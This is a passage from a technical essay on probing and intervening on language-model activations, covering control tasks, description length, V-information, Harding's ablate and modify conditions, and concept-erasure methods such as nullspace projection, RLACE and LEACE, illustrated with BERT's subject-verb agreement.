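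There are also objections to the test. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues object that its labels ignore context. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label, unlike in the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If the activations make words easy to identify, random labels attached to those words become easy too. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48 per cent on random labels. By selectivity it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

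More recent studies adapt the control to the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help it answer correctly when copied into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

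For the agreement sentences, the simplest precaution is to test probes on nouns absent from their training data, so that they can't succeed by memorising nouns. This does not rule out every shortcut. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode a path that a language model had not chosen, and realised that a probe could identify the chosen path and infer the other by elimination. When Sion matched the cases to remove this shortcut, accuracy was 52.1 per cent, not significantly better than guessing.

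### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activation vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover all the labels.

In the "online" version, Alice sends the first small block of labels without using a probe. She and Bob then each train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. With K possible labels and blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is:

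$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(\text{labels } t_i{+}1 \text{ to } t_{i+1} \mid \text{their vectors}\big)$$

Here θᵢ stands for the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. A probe that learns the task from few examples gives a short code. Another version directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and Voita and Titov found that the two versions gave consistent results.

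"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" compared real part-of-speech tags with random tags on ELMo's lowest layer, which encodes words without context. A large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), which would suggest that the layer encoded random labels better than parts of speech. Description length, for which lower is better, gave the sensible order. Measured with an online code, it was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong order eight times, while description length gave the right order every time.

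This makes description length a more reliable score for comparing layers, but a long description length isn't a good reason to exclude a proxy. Description length measures how quickly a researcher can learn a decoder from labelled examples. BERT's later layers learned from a vast amount of text, and may use a decoder that a probe would need far more examples to find. When description length includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, it also depends on prior assumptions about which weights are likely. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out that a researcher can choose those assumptions to favour a particular probe.

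### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* treats the choice of probe as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The method is to train many probes of different complexity, plot their accuracy against their complexity, and keep each probe unless another is both simpler and more accurate. The remaining probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. Harding cites this work to support the size constraint.

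The paper shows that optimising for accuracy alone or simplicity alone leads to absurd results. BERT's vectors preserve nearly everything in the sentence, so the most accurate probe reflects the sentence rather than the network. If only simplicity counts, the best representation is a "one-hot" vector, which only identifies the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors beat BERT at part-of-speech tagging at every level of probe complexity. Looking up each word's tag in the training data was enough to reach 72 to 87 per cent accuracy in the five languages tested.

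Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need harder tasks. On full parsing, where the probe has to recover the structure of a whole sentence, BERT's summary score for English was 0.57, compared with 0.32 for one-hot vectors. In our example, a dictionary could supply the grammatical number of "man", so a probe for the number of the noun at that position may just be identifying the word. Decoding the number of the verb's subject at the masked position would be a better test, because the word there doesn't indicate that number.

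The curve also can't show where the component lies on it. BERT's later layers could use a simple, slightly inaccurate decoder or a more complex, more accurate one, and both may be on the curve. Different measures of complexity don't always agree, and the paper calls evaluating a probe's complexity "a very open problem".

### Information available to a limited decoder

All these limits restrict which decoders count. V-information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how much information is available under any such restriction. Let V be the set of permitted decoders. Then:

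$$I_V(h \to Z) = H_V(Z) - H_V(Z \mid h)$$

$$H_V(Z \mid h) = \inf_{q \in V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Z \mid h)\big]$$

The second line is the lowest expected loss that any decoder in V can achieve using the vector, and H_V(Z) is the lowest without the vector. V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible decoder, and can be lower if V is smaller. In the modulo-97 model, the vector had little V-information about the answer when V contained only linear probes, but a great deal when V contained networks like the model's own output step.

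Processing can never increase mutual information, but it can increase V-information by making a property easier to extract. Hewitt gives an example in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* of a box that solves hard logic puzzles but writes its answers in a made-up code, with "blep" for true and "fren" for false, or the reverse. The box adds no mutual information, because the puzzle already determines whether a solution exists, but it spares anyone with limited computing power almost all the computation needed to find the answer.

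Training a probe estimates V-information, so the researcher has to choose V. A natural choice is the set of decoders that the component could implement.

### Giving the probe the component's own architecture

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the component if the question is how much information that component could extract. The paper offers this principle as a replacement for general arguments about simplicity. For a network's final linear step, the principle gives a linear probe, but for other components it can give a quite different one.

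They applied it to attention heads and syntax. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, so that "man" in our example depends on the verb. To build their attentional probe, they took the formula a head uses to compute attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top (Q r_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}$$

Here rᵢ is the vector at word i, and K and Q are the key and query matrices. The probe has the same dimensions as a real head, but its matrices start random. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of this product over all possible trees. The team trained K and Q to make the correct trees probable, leaving the language model unchanged.

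Using a more powerful network as the decoder, they estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. The attentional probe extracted 28.0 bits from layer 7 of a multilingual version of BERT, 90 per cent of that estimate. It extracted 27.7 bits from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, two related models. It extracted much less from an untrained network, so the information doesn't come from the architecture alone.

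They also tested a more constrained "structural" probe, in which K and Q are the same matrix. This forces the raw score between two words to be the same in both directions, a constraint that real heads don't have. The probe recovered only about 23 bits, so restricting a probe out of caution can make it miss about five bits that a real head could extract.

Finally, they put the attention weights from BERT's own heads into the same tree formula. No single head came close to producing syntax trees. Different heads could still handle different links in the tree, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

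The 28-bit figure differs from these results because it describes what a head could extract, not what one does extract. A trained head is one setting of K and Q, and the probe's training searches over all settings, so the best probe should extract at least as much as any real head. The team therefore treats its figure as an upper bound on what a head actually extracts. It is unknown how close the bound is to the actual amount. The bound also depends on training finding a near-optimal probe, since a badly trained probe would give a bound that is too low.

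The principle is useful for choosing proxies because the argument for requiring them to agree works only if one of them matches the component's own decoder. Any decoder the component has must fit the component's architecture, so a set of probes with that architecture is unlikely to leave it out. The match isn't perfect, because the researcher has to add a step, such as the tree formula, that turns the component's output into labels.

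The principle allows too many probes. With the dimensions of standard BERT, K and Q together contain about 98,000 weights, and many settings of those weights might succeed yet give different results for a given sentence. The proxy set therefore still needs a limit on the size of the weights. The principle is also hard to apply to large components. A probe that copied layers 7 to 12 would need so much training data that a poor result might reflect the training more than the network. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this problem for probes that resemble the whole of BERT.

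Some later work also derives limits on probes from the network's architecture. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) starts from the fact that two models can behave identically even if their final-layer activations differ by an affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). A family of probes should therefore work equally well before and after such a change. Linear probes with a constant term meet this requirement, as do polynomials up to a fixed degree, which gives a principled way to add nonlinearity one degree at a time. Testing whether a component actually reads its activations as a probe does requires interventions, such as the one Sharma and colleagues made on attention.

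### Standing in for a component and locating information

Much of the disagreement about probe design comes from using probes for two different purposes. Harding distinguishes probes that act as proxies for a component from probes that show where in the network a property is easiest to extract. Hewitt is interested in ease of extraction because other systems may reuse a network's activations in ways its designers never planned. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the original network uses the information.

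A locator needs to give different results at different layers, so it should be weak. A powerful probe may succeed at almost every layer, which doesn't help identify where to look. Selectivity and description length can distinguish layers with similar accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. They suggest that accuracy is higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

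A proxy needs to resemble the component, even if that makes it a poor locator. In the modulo-97 model, a linear locator would have led the researcher away from the activations that the output step was reading successfully. A nonlinear probe modelled on the output step would be a much better proxy, but it might also succeed at layers where the answer is still hard to extract.

Conditional probing, which Hewitt describes, gives one probe a simple baseline, such as the word's context-free vector, and another both the baseline and the activation vector. The difference in their performance shows what the activation vector adds. This is a good way to find the layer where BERT starts to encode grammatical number from context. But the second probe shouldn't be used as a proxy for the downstream component, because it receives an input that the component may not have.

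Even a probe that is good at locating a property only suggests where to intervene, because the layers where the property is easiest to decode are not always the ones where changing it has the most effect.

### Assembling a proxy set

For the number of the subject in our example, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Choose the component and list its operations.** For the value step of one head, use linear probes. For a whole layer, add probes with one hidden layer. For everything later, use both kinds and accept that they are rough models.
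2. **Choose the sentences.** Include many in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, and keep some nouns entirely out of the training data. Set the success threshold before looking at any results.
3. **Train probes that really differ.** Logistic regression with a penalty on the weights has a single best solution, so changing the random seed gives the same linear probe again. Vary the training sentences and the strength of the penalty instead.
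4. **Remove unsuitable probes.** Drop those that miss the threshold or depend on a shortcut the component couldn't use. Low selectivity is a reason to investigate a probe, but not enough to exclude it. Also check that the method can detect a property that is certainly present, so that a failure means something.
5. **Search for disagreement.** For each sentence that matters, run the search described earlier for a successful probe that gives the opposite answer.
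6. **Repeat for other properties.** The control condition needs proxies for every property that an intervention should leave alone.

Researchers have not agreed on how many probes to use. Harding asks only for "sufficiently many". Voita and Titov used five random seeds, Hewitt and Liang compared ten probes of each kind, and *Pareto Probing* trained 100 linear and 50 nonlinear probes for each combination of language, representation and task.

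If a fraction p of the probes that a training method produces would disagree with the rest about a sentence, the chance that n independent probes all agree is at most about (1 − p)ⁿ when p is small. So if ten probes agree, up to about a quarter of all such probes could still disagree, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in twenty takes 59 agreeing probes. I would start with ten of each kind to check for obvious disagreement, and train about 60 before relying on a reading. Probes trained on overlapping data are not fully independent, so even 60 may overstate the agreement, which is why the search in step 5 is still needed.

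*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) calculates the number of probes to train by multiplying the numbers of representations, properties, kinds of probe and settings for each kind. One layer, four properties, two kinds of probe and 60 settings for each kind require 480 probes. Training this many is practical because the researcher can save the activations once and reuse them for every probe. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that training 1,272 nonlinear probes added about 50 minutes on a single modern chip.

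## Removing the information to test whether it is used

Once a researcher has a set of proxies for BERT's later layers, they can use Harding's test to check whether the choice between "waves" and "wave" depends on the information about number in the vector at "man". The test sets one requirement for the intervention and another for the change in the output.

### The ablate condition

An intervention is a function a that takes an activation vector and returns a changed one, which the later layers then process in place of the original. It meets the ablate condition if every proxy g is less certain about the property after the change than before:

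$$H\big(g(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g(h(s))\big) \quad \text{for every proxy } g$$

The intervention must also meet the control condition, by leaving the predictions of proxies for other properties nearly unchanged.

To avoid false negatives, Harding requires the intervention to make every proxy less certain. If the later layers decode grammatical number in a way that the intervention doesn't disturb, BERT will choose the verb as accurately as before, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use the information.

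Suppose the researcher deletes a direction that proxies A and B both rely on, but that proxy C ignores.

| Proxy | "Singular" before | "Singular" after | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

This intervention fails the ablate condition because C can still decode number, even though A and B now do little better than guessing. If BERT still prefers "waves" as strongly as before, it may not use the number information, or it may decode it the way C does.

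The condition requires only a small change in each proxy. If A had gone only from 0.95 to 0.94, its entropy would have risen from 0.29 to 0.33 bits, which is enough to count, but any effect on the verb would probably be too small to detect. The definition also allows interventions that replace the information instead of removing it. If A had gone from 0.95 to 0.20, its entropy would have risen to 0.72 bits, but A would now favour "plural". To test removal, a researcher should aim for an even split.

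### What counts as getting worse

After a successful ablation, the output must get worse in the expected way. In the referee's example, a change from 99 per cent "is" to an even split between "is" and "are" meets this requirement, but a shift to "was" and "were" doesn't.

The two cases differ in the total probability of all the singular forms, which falls from 99 to 50 per cent in the first and stays at 99 per cent in the second. It therefore makes sense to compare the total probabilities the model gives to singular and plural forms, rather than measure its accuracy at predicting the exact word.

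Harding adds that a larger drop is stronger evidence, other things being equal, and suggests focusing on inputs the network handled correctly before the intervention. If BERT already preferred "wave", it would be unclear how much worse its output should get. Harding sets no minimum size for the drop, since the threshold depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

### Iterative nullspace projection

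The simplest way to remove a property is to delete the direction that a linear probe uses. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the intervention subtracts the part of the activation vector that lies along ŵ:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every sentence, so it always makes the same prediction (an even split, if the probe has no constant term). But other directions often carry some of the same information, and a new probe can find them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the deletion, a method they call iterative nullspace projection:

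1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activation vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the probe's nullspace, which is the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero. With two labels, this deletes one direction, as in the formula above.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, and project them again.
4. Stop when no new linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
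5. Combine the projections into one matrix P, and multiply the activation vector by P while the network runs.

Each new probe's weights are perpendicular to those of the earlier probes, because the projected vectors have no component along the deleted directions. P therefore deletes all these directions at once, and applying it again changes nothing (P² = P).

The team tested the method on gender information in GloVe, which represents each word as one fixed list of numbers. At first, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 per cent. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent, because the method removes only what linear classifiers can use.

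Erasure that succeeds over a whole dataset can also fail in parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be undecodable when all professions are pooled but still decodable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing a property overall from erasing it within each group that matters to the task. In our example, the subject's number could be undecodable over all the sentences but still decodable among those where the nearest noun is plural, like the one about the man and the children, so testing these sentences separately would be sensible.

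### Early results on BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether BERT uses linguistic properties, such as part of speech, to predict words. They erased each property from BERT's activations with iterative nullspace projection and measured how much worse its predictions became. Deleting any large set of directions does some damage, so they compared the results with deleting the same number of random directions. They found no correlation between how well a probe could predict a property and how much erasing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

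Lasri and colleagues applied the same method to grammatical number in 2022, using sentences from Wikipedia. They compared the singular and plural forms of the same verb, which covers much of what Harding's "expected way" clause requires, because a general shift to the past tense would not by itself make BERT rate "go" as more likely than "goes".

The team erased number either from the vector at the subject noun or from the vector at the masked verb. This lowered BERT's accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

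| Layer | Erased at the noun | Erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

Deleting equally many random directions at these layers lowered accuracy by at most 1 point, so the damage came specifically from erasing grammatical number. Erasing number from a noun's vector in layer 6 meant deleting 48 of the 768 directions. BERT unsurprisingly still got many verbs right afterwards, since some of the information had already reached other words, which the intervention didn't change.

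One intervention in the experiment clearly missed the component's decoder. BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. When the team deleted from the noun's vector the directions that probes trained on verbs had found, BERT's accuracy did not fall. A researcher who had tried only this intervention might have concluded that BERT doesn't use the noun's number. Harding's success requirement offers some protection against this mistake, because at the lowest layers the verb probes systematically gave the wrong number for nouns and so could not have been proxies.

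### The refit test

Deleting the one direction that a probe uses usually leaves the information in place, as Yuhang Jiang shows in *Refit the Probe* (June 2026). Many researchers still delete only that direction and then measure how much worse the network does.

Jiang trained small four-layer networks on three tasks. In Parity, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each step whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In Dyck, it reports how deeply the current bracket is nested. In S₃, it tracks the combined result of successive reorderings of three items. The networks included transformers, which use attention, and Mamba models, which use a running state instead.

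In the refit test, Jiang deleted a probe's direction from the activations and then trained a new probe on the changed activations. At the first layer of the transformer trained on Dyck, accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. At the last layer of the Mamba trained on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Across all tasks, architectures and training runs, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 cases. A probe with more than two labels uses several directions, but deleting all of them didn't stop a new probe from recovering the labels either.

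Jiang explains the result with an example that has only two coordinates. Suppose a network stores a label y twice:

$$h = (y, y)$$

If the probe uses the first coordinate, deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without loss. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first coordinate, even though y is still present, and doesn't change if it uses the second.

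In the experiments, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9 per cent of the networks' above-chance accuracy on Parity and S₃, but close to a third of the transformer's on Dyck. Jiang concludes that the size of the drop cannot show whether the network needs the property.

This is right about whether the network needs the information, but Harding's test is about whether the network uses it, which is a weaker claim. In the two-coordinate example, a network that fails without the first coordinate was certainly using it, even if it could have used the second. Harding also requires every proxy to become less certain in order to avoid false negatives, and a large drop isn't a negative result. So a large drop after an incomplete deletion can still be good evidence of use if the damage is specific to the property. Jiang's controls partly support that specificity, because deleting random directions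 with similar variance had almost no effect. A small drop after an incomplete deletion is almost no evidence either way.

Some small drops in accuracy are also uninformative because deleting the probe's direction barely changes the activations. Researchers usually rescale activations before training a probe, and converting the probe's direction back to the original scale gives extra weight to the components that vary least. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on Parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 0.02 per cent, which would be unsurprising whether or not the model used parity.

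### Why a successful refit fails the ablate condition

The refit test follows from Harding's definition, at least for interventions that are projections. Suppose a researcher applies a projection P to the activations and then trains a linear probe g that succeeds on the projected vectors. We can combine the two into a probe for the original vectors:

$$g_P(h) = g(Ph)$$

This combined probe has three important features:

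- **It is linear.** If g multiplies its input by a matrix W, then g_P multiplies h by the matrix WP.
- **It is successful.** For every sentence, g_P makes the same prediction from the original vector as g makes from the projected one, so the two probes have the same loss.
- **P doesn't change its predictions.** Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so

$$g_P(Ph) = g(PPh) = g(Ph) = g_P(h)$$

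The intervention therefore leaves the entropy of g_P's prediction unchanged. The ablate condition requires this entropy to rise for every proxy, so if g_P is a proxy, P fails the condition on every sentence in the task.

Excluding g_P from the proxy set would be hard to justify. The rank of WP is never higher than the rank of W, so g_P is no larger than g by Harding's measure of size. If P is an orthogonal projection, as in iterative nullspace projection, the norm of WP is also no larger than the norm of W, so any limit on the norm that allows g also allows g_P. BERT's later layers don't have to use the cues that a probe finds first, so g_P could still belong in the proxy set even if ordinary training on the original activations would settle on stronger cues and never find it.

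Passing the refit test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for meeting the ablate condition with linear proxies. The refit test measures average loss over many sentences, while the ablate condition concerns each proxy's certainty about one vector. After a projection, every refitted probe might fail even though proxy A still gives "singular" 0.95 for the man, because A could be just as confident about other sentences and often wrong. The researcher should also compare the proxies' entropies on the sentences of interest before and after the intervention.

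### Deleting the whole subspace

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to delete directions until no linear probe beat chance or a fixed number had been deleted. To compare tasks, Jiang divided the drop in accuracy by the network's original accuracy above chance, so 0 means no drop and 1 means accuracy fell to chance.

For the four-layer networks, this reversed the earlier result on Parity and S₃. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98, while deleting the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 0.039. The networks depended heavily on this information, even though the small drops from deleting one direction had suggested that they didn't use it.

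The exception was Mamba on Parity, where the drop averaged 0.46 but varied widely between training runs. In one run, deleting 23 directions reduced the refitted probe's score to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, yet the network still solved the task. The directions were deleted at the last layer, which left very little computation to recover the answer. One possible explanation is that networks like this usually rescale their activations just before the output, a nonlinear step that could use information a linear probe misses.

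Jiang also tested two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Jiang deleted up to 256 directions from their 768-dimensional activation vectors.

| Model and task | Probe accuracy before | Refitted probe after | Relative drop | Drop for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Parity | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba, Parity | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
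| Pythia, Dyck | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Mamba, Dyck | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

The Parity results are good evidence that both models use information that linear probes can find. However, the deletion was incomplete, as only 4 of the 16 combinations of model, task and training run reached chance before the limit. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. The drops also varied a lot across the four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. The Dyck results are harder to interpret, especially for Pythia, because deleting a random third of all directions was already very damaging.

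The drops could also be larger than losing parity alone would cause, because the deleted directions may carry other information that the models need. Deleting random directions is an imperfect check on this, because they may carry less of that information.

### Deleting fewer directions

Up to 256 directions seems like a lot to delete for a property with only two labels. Later methods need far fewer because they choose the directions differently.

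Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up the problem as a game between two players, in a method called RLACE. One player deletes k directions to make the property as hard to predict as possible, and the other looks for the linear predictor θ that does best on what is left:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big)$$

Here xₙ is a vector, yₙ is its label, ℓ is the loss, and P ranges over projections that delete k directions. The paper proves that iterative nullspace projection can delete more directions than necessary when the predictor is a linear regression. The method deletes the direction that the best predictor uses, but the optimal choice is the direction in which the vectors covary with the label. With two labels, the optimal direction is the difference between the average vectors for "singular" and "plural".

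The earlier example with two copies of y shows why this matters. If the copies were identical, a probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights would rely on both equally, and deleting its direction would remove both. But real activations are noisy. If the second copy is noisier than the first, the best probe relies mostly on the first, and deleting its direction leaves much of the second. The average activations for the two labels still differ by the same amount in both coordinates, so the difference between these averages points along (1, 1). Deleting that direction instead leaves only the difference between the two coordinates, which has the same average for both labels.

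*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction if and only if the average vector is the same for every label. Equal averages are sufficient because cross-entropy is a convex function of a linear probe's scores. The probe's average loss on all the "singular" vectors is therefore at least its loss on their average, and the same is true for "plural". If the two averages are the same vector, the probe can do no better than a constant prediction.

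The method named in the title, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two labels, this removes at most one direction. Applying it a second time changes nothing, so the argument about refitted probes also holds, as long as linear probes can include a constant term.

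A simpler method also deletes one direction, computed from averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender information from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, while disturbing the relations between other words less.

In principle, then, deleting one well-chosen direction would be enough to prevent any linear probe from recovering parity, as measured by cross-entropy loss. Repeating Jiang's experiment with LEACE would help determine how much of the drops of 0.71 and 0.89 came from losing parity and how much from losing everything else in the deleted directions.

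### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

To see whether the layer where a property is easiest to decode is also the most sensitive one, Jiang deleted a single probe direction at each layer of the pretrained models in turn. On Dyck, the largest drop always came at an earlier layer than the highest probe accuracy. The drops here are percentages of the model's accuracy above chance, and the first layer is layer 0:

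| Model | Most readable layer | Drop there | Most damaging layer | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

In Mamba-130M, deleting one direction had almost no effect at the most readable layer but a very large effect four layers earlier, which a test of only the most readable layer would have missed. Deleting one direction doesn't remove the information, so these figures show where each model is most sensitive to losing one direction, not where it relies most on nesting depth. The drops also varied widely between training runs, and for Pythia-160M on Parity, the most readable layer was also the most sensitive one.

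The "most readable layer" can also be close to arbitrary. On Dyck, probes for the four-layer networks reached perfect accuracy at two to four consecutive layers. In the four-layer Mamba, the layer chosen as most readable was the third in some runs and the fourth in others. Deleting a direction worsened performance by a relative 0.12 to 0.14 at the third layer but did not worsen it at the fourth, so averaging over the runs would have mixed two different results. Jiang uses the earliest layer where accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum. Testing every layer, where practical, avoids having to choose.

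### Information that linear probes cannot find

All these methods target linear probes, but BERT's later layers are not linear. Suppose two entries in the vector are each either 1 or −1, and the subject is singular when they match and plural when they differ. The average vector is (0, 0) for both labels, so no linear probe can do better than guessing, and LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged because there is nothing to remove. But a small neural network could perfectly classify the subject as singular or plural.

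The argument about refitted probes also applies to nonlinear probes. If a nonlinear probe succeeds after a projection, multiplying its first-layer weights by P gives a probe of the same size that succeeds on the original activations and makes the same predictions with or without the projection. So if the proxy set includes small neural networks, the projection that left one of them with 85.0 per cent accuracy on gender probably fails the ablate condition.

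Researchers have also tried to erase nonlinearly encoded information. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the game behind RLACE to nonlinear predictors, but Jiang notes that protecting against one kind of nonlinear predictor did not protect against another. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the property and uses its gradients to decide how to change each vector. Replacing every activation vector with the same constant vector would hide the property from every decoder, but it would also remove all other information. How to hide a property from every plausible nonlinear decoder without removing everything else remains an open problem.

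*LEACE* points to evidence that networks encode many features in linear subspaces, which suggests that linear methods may often be enough. It also proposes erasing the property at every layer in turn, so that later layers can't make it linearly decodable again. This is useful for testing whether a network depends on a property at all, but it can't show that the vector at "man" in layer 6 was responsible.

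Whether removing what linear probes can find is enough depends on the component. It is enough for the value step of an attention head, which is linear. But the layers after layer 6 might use the grammatical number of "man" nonlinearly. BERT could then still choose the right verb after a complete linear erasure, so an unchanged output wouldn't show that it doesn't use the number.

Jiang compared linear probes with small neural networks at four of the most readable layers, and the neural networks were at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate. But this comparison used the original activations, where the linear probes were already close to perfect, so it can't show how much a nonlinear probe could recover after the linear information is deleted. Refitting a small neural network alongside the linear probe after each deletion would test this directly.

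## Intervening to change what is read

Making the proxies uncertain tests whether BERT's choice of verb depends on number, but not whether the later layers treat "man" as singular or plural. A researcher can test that by pushing the vector towards "plural" and checking whether BERT switches from "waves" to "wave". This is a stricter test than ablation, because general damage to the vector could easily lead BERT to give the two forms similar probabilities, but is less likely to make it strongly favour the wrong one.

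### The modify condition

Harding states the requirement with the KL divergence, which measures how far a prediction p is from a target distribution q:

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z)\log_2\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as p gives less probability to the labels that are likely under q. If the target q puts all its probability on "plural", the formula reduces to −log₂ p(plural), which is the cross-entropy loss from probe training.

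An intervention a meets the modify condition for a target q if it brings every proxy's prediction closer to q:

$$D_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, g(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, g(h(s))\big) \quad \text{for every proxy } g$$

As with ablation, the intervention must also meet the control condition.

Suppose the target is "plural" and the researcher changes the vector at "man" with these results:

| Proxy | "Plural" before | "Plural" after | Divergence before (bits) | Divergence after (bits) |
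|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 4.32 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 3.32 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

The intervention fails because C's output hasn't changed. The average divergence falls from 2.99 to 0.72 bits, so a researcher who looked only at the average would think the intervention had worked. Because it failed, an unchanged choice of verb would be inconclusive, as it was with the failed ablation. A switch to "wave" would still be evidence that BERT uses something A and B detect, provided other properties stayed the same.

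The condition requires only that each proxy move closer to the target, so a proxy can overshoot an intermediate target and still satisfy it. Suppose the target is "singular 0.70" and a proxy goes from 0.95 to 0.40. Its divergence falls from 0.47 to 0.27 bits, although the proxy now favours "plural". Researchers should therefore report where each proxy ends up as well as whether it got closer.

### Correcting a misrepresentation

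Harding calls the change a correct intervention when the target is the true label, and uses it to define misrepresentation. A vector misrepresents a property of an input if a correct intervention on it improves the network's output in an expected way. The inputs to test are therefore the ones the network gets wrong.

Harding's example is a version of BERT trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects this one:

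> John danced waltzes across the room.

A researcher suggests that BERT takes "waltzes" for a verb, which would leave the sentence with one verb too many. The test would go like this:

1. Train proxies for part of speech at some layer, and apply them to the vector at "waltzes".
2. Change the vector so that every proxy moves towards "noun", while proxies for other properties stay nearly the same.
3. Run the remaining layers and see whether BERT gives "grammatical" a higher probability.

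If it does, the vector at that layer misrepresented the word. Repeating the test at other layers would help show where the mistake arises.

The change might simply push BERT towards answering "grammatical" for any sentence. To check, the researcher could make the same change in an ungrammatical sentence that also uses "waltzes" as a noun, such as "John danced waltzes the across room", which BERT should still label ungrammatical.

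The definition also covers cases where every proxy already favours the right label. If the proxies gave the correct label, "noun", a probability of 0.80, and raising this to 0.95 improved the output, the original vector would count as misrepresenting the word. It seems better to call this a weak representation and to reserve "misrepresentation" for cases where the proxies favour a wrong label.

Sometimes the true value is uncertain. In another of Harding's invented examples, GPT-3 is given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell, but when "she" is changed to "he", it answers that the doctor was. One explanation is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. The sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so a reasonable true distribution would be an even split between male and female. Correcting the vector would then mean making the proxies uncertain,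 as in an ablation.

### Moving the vector across the probes' boundaries

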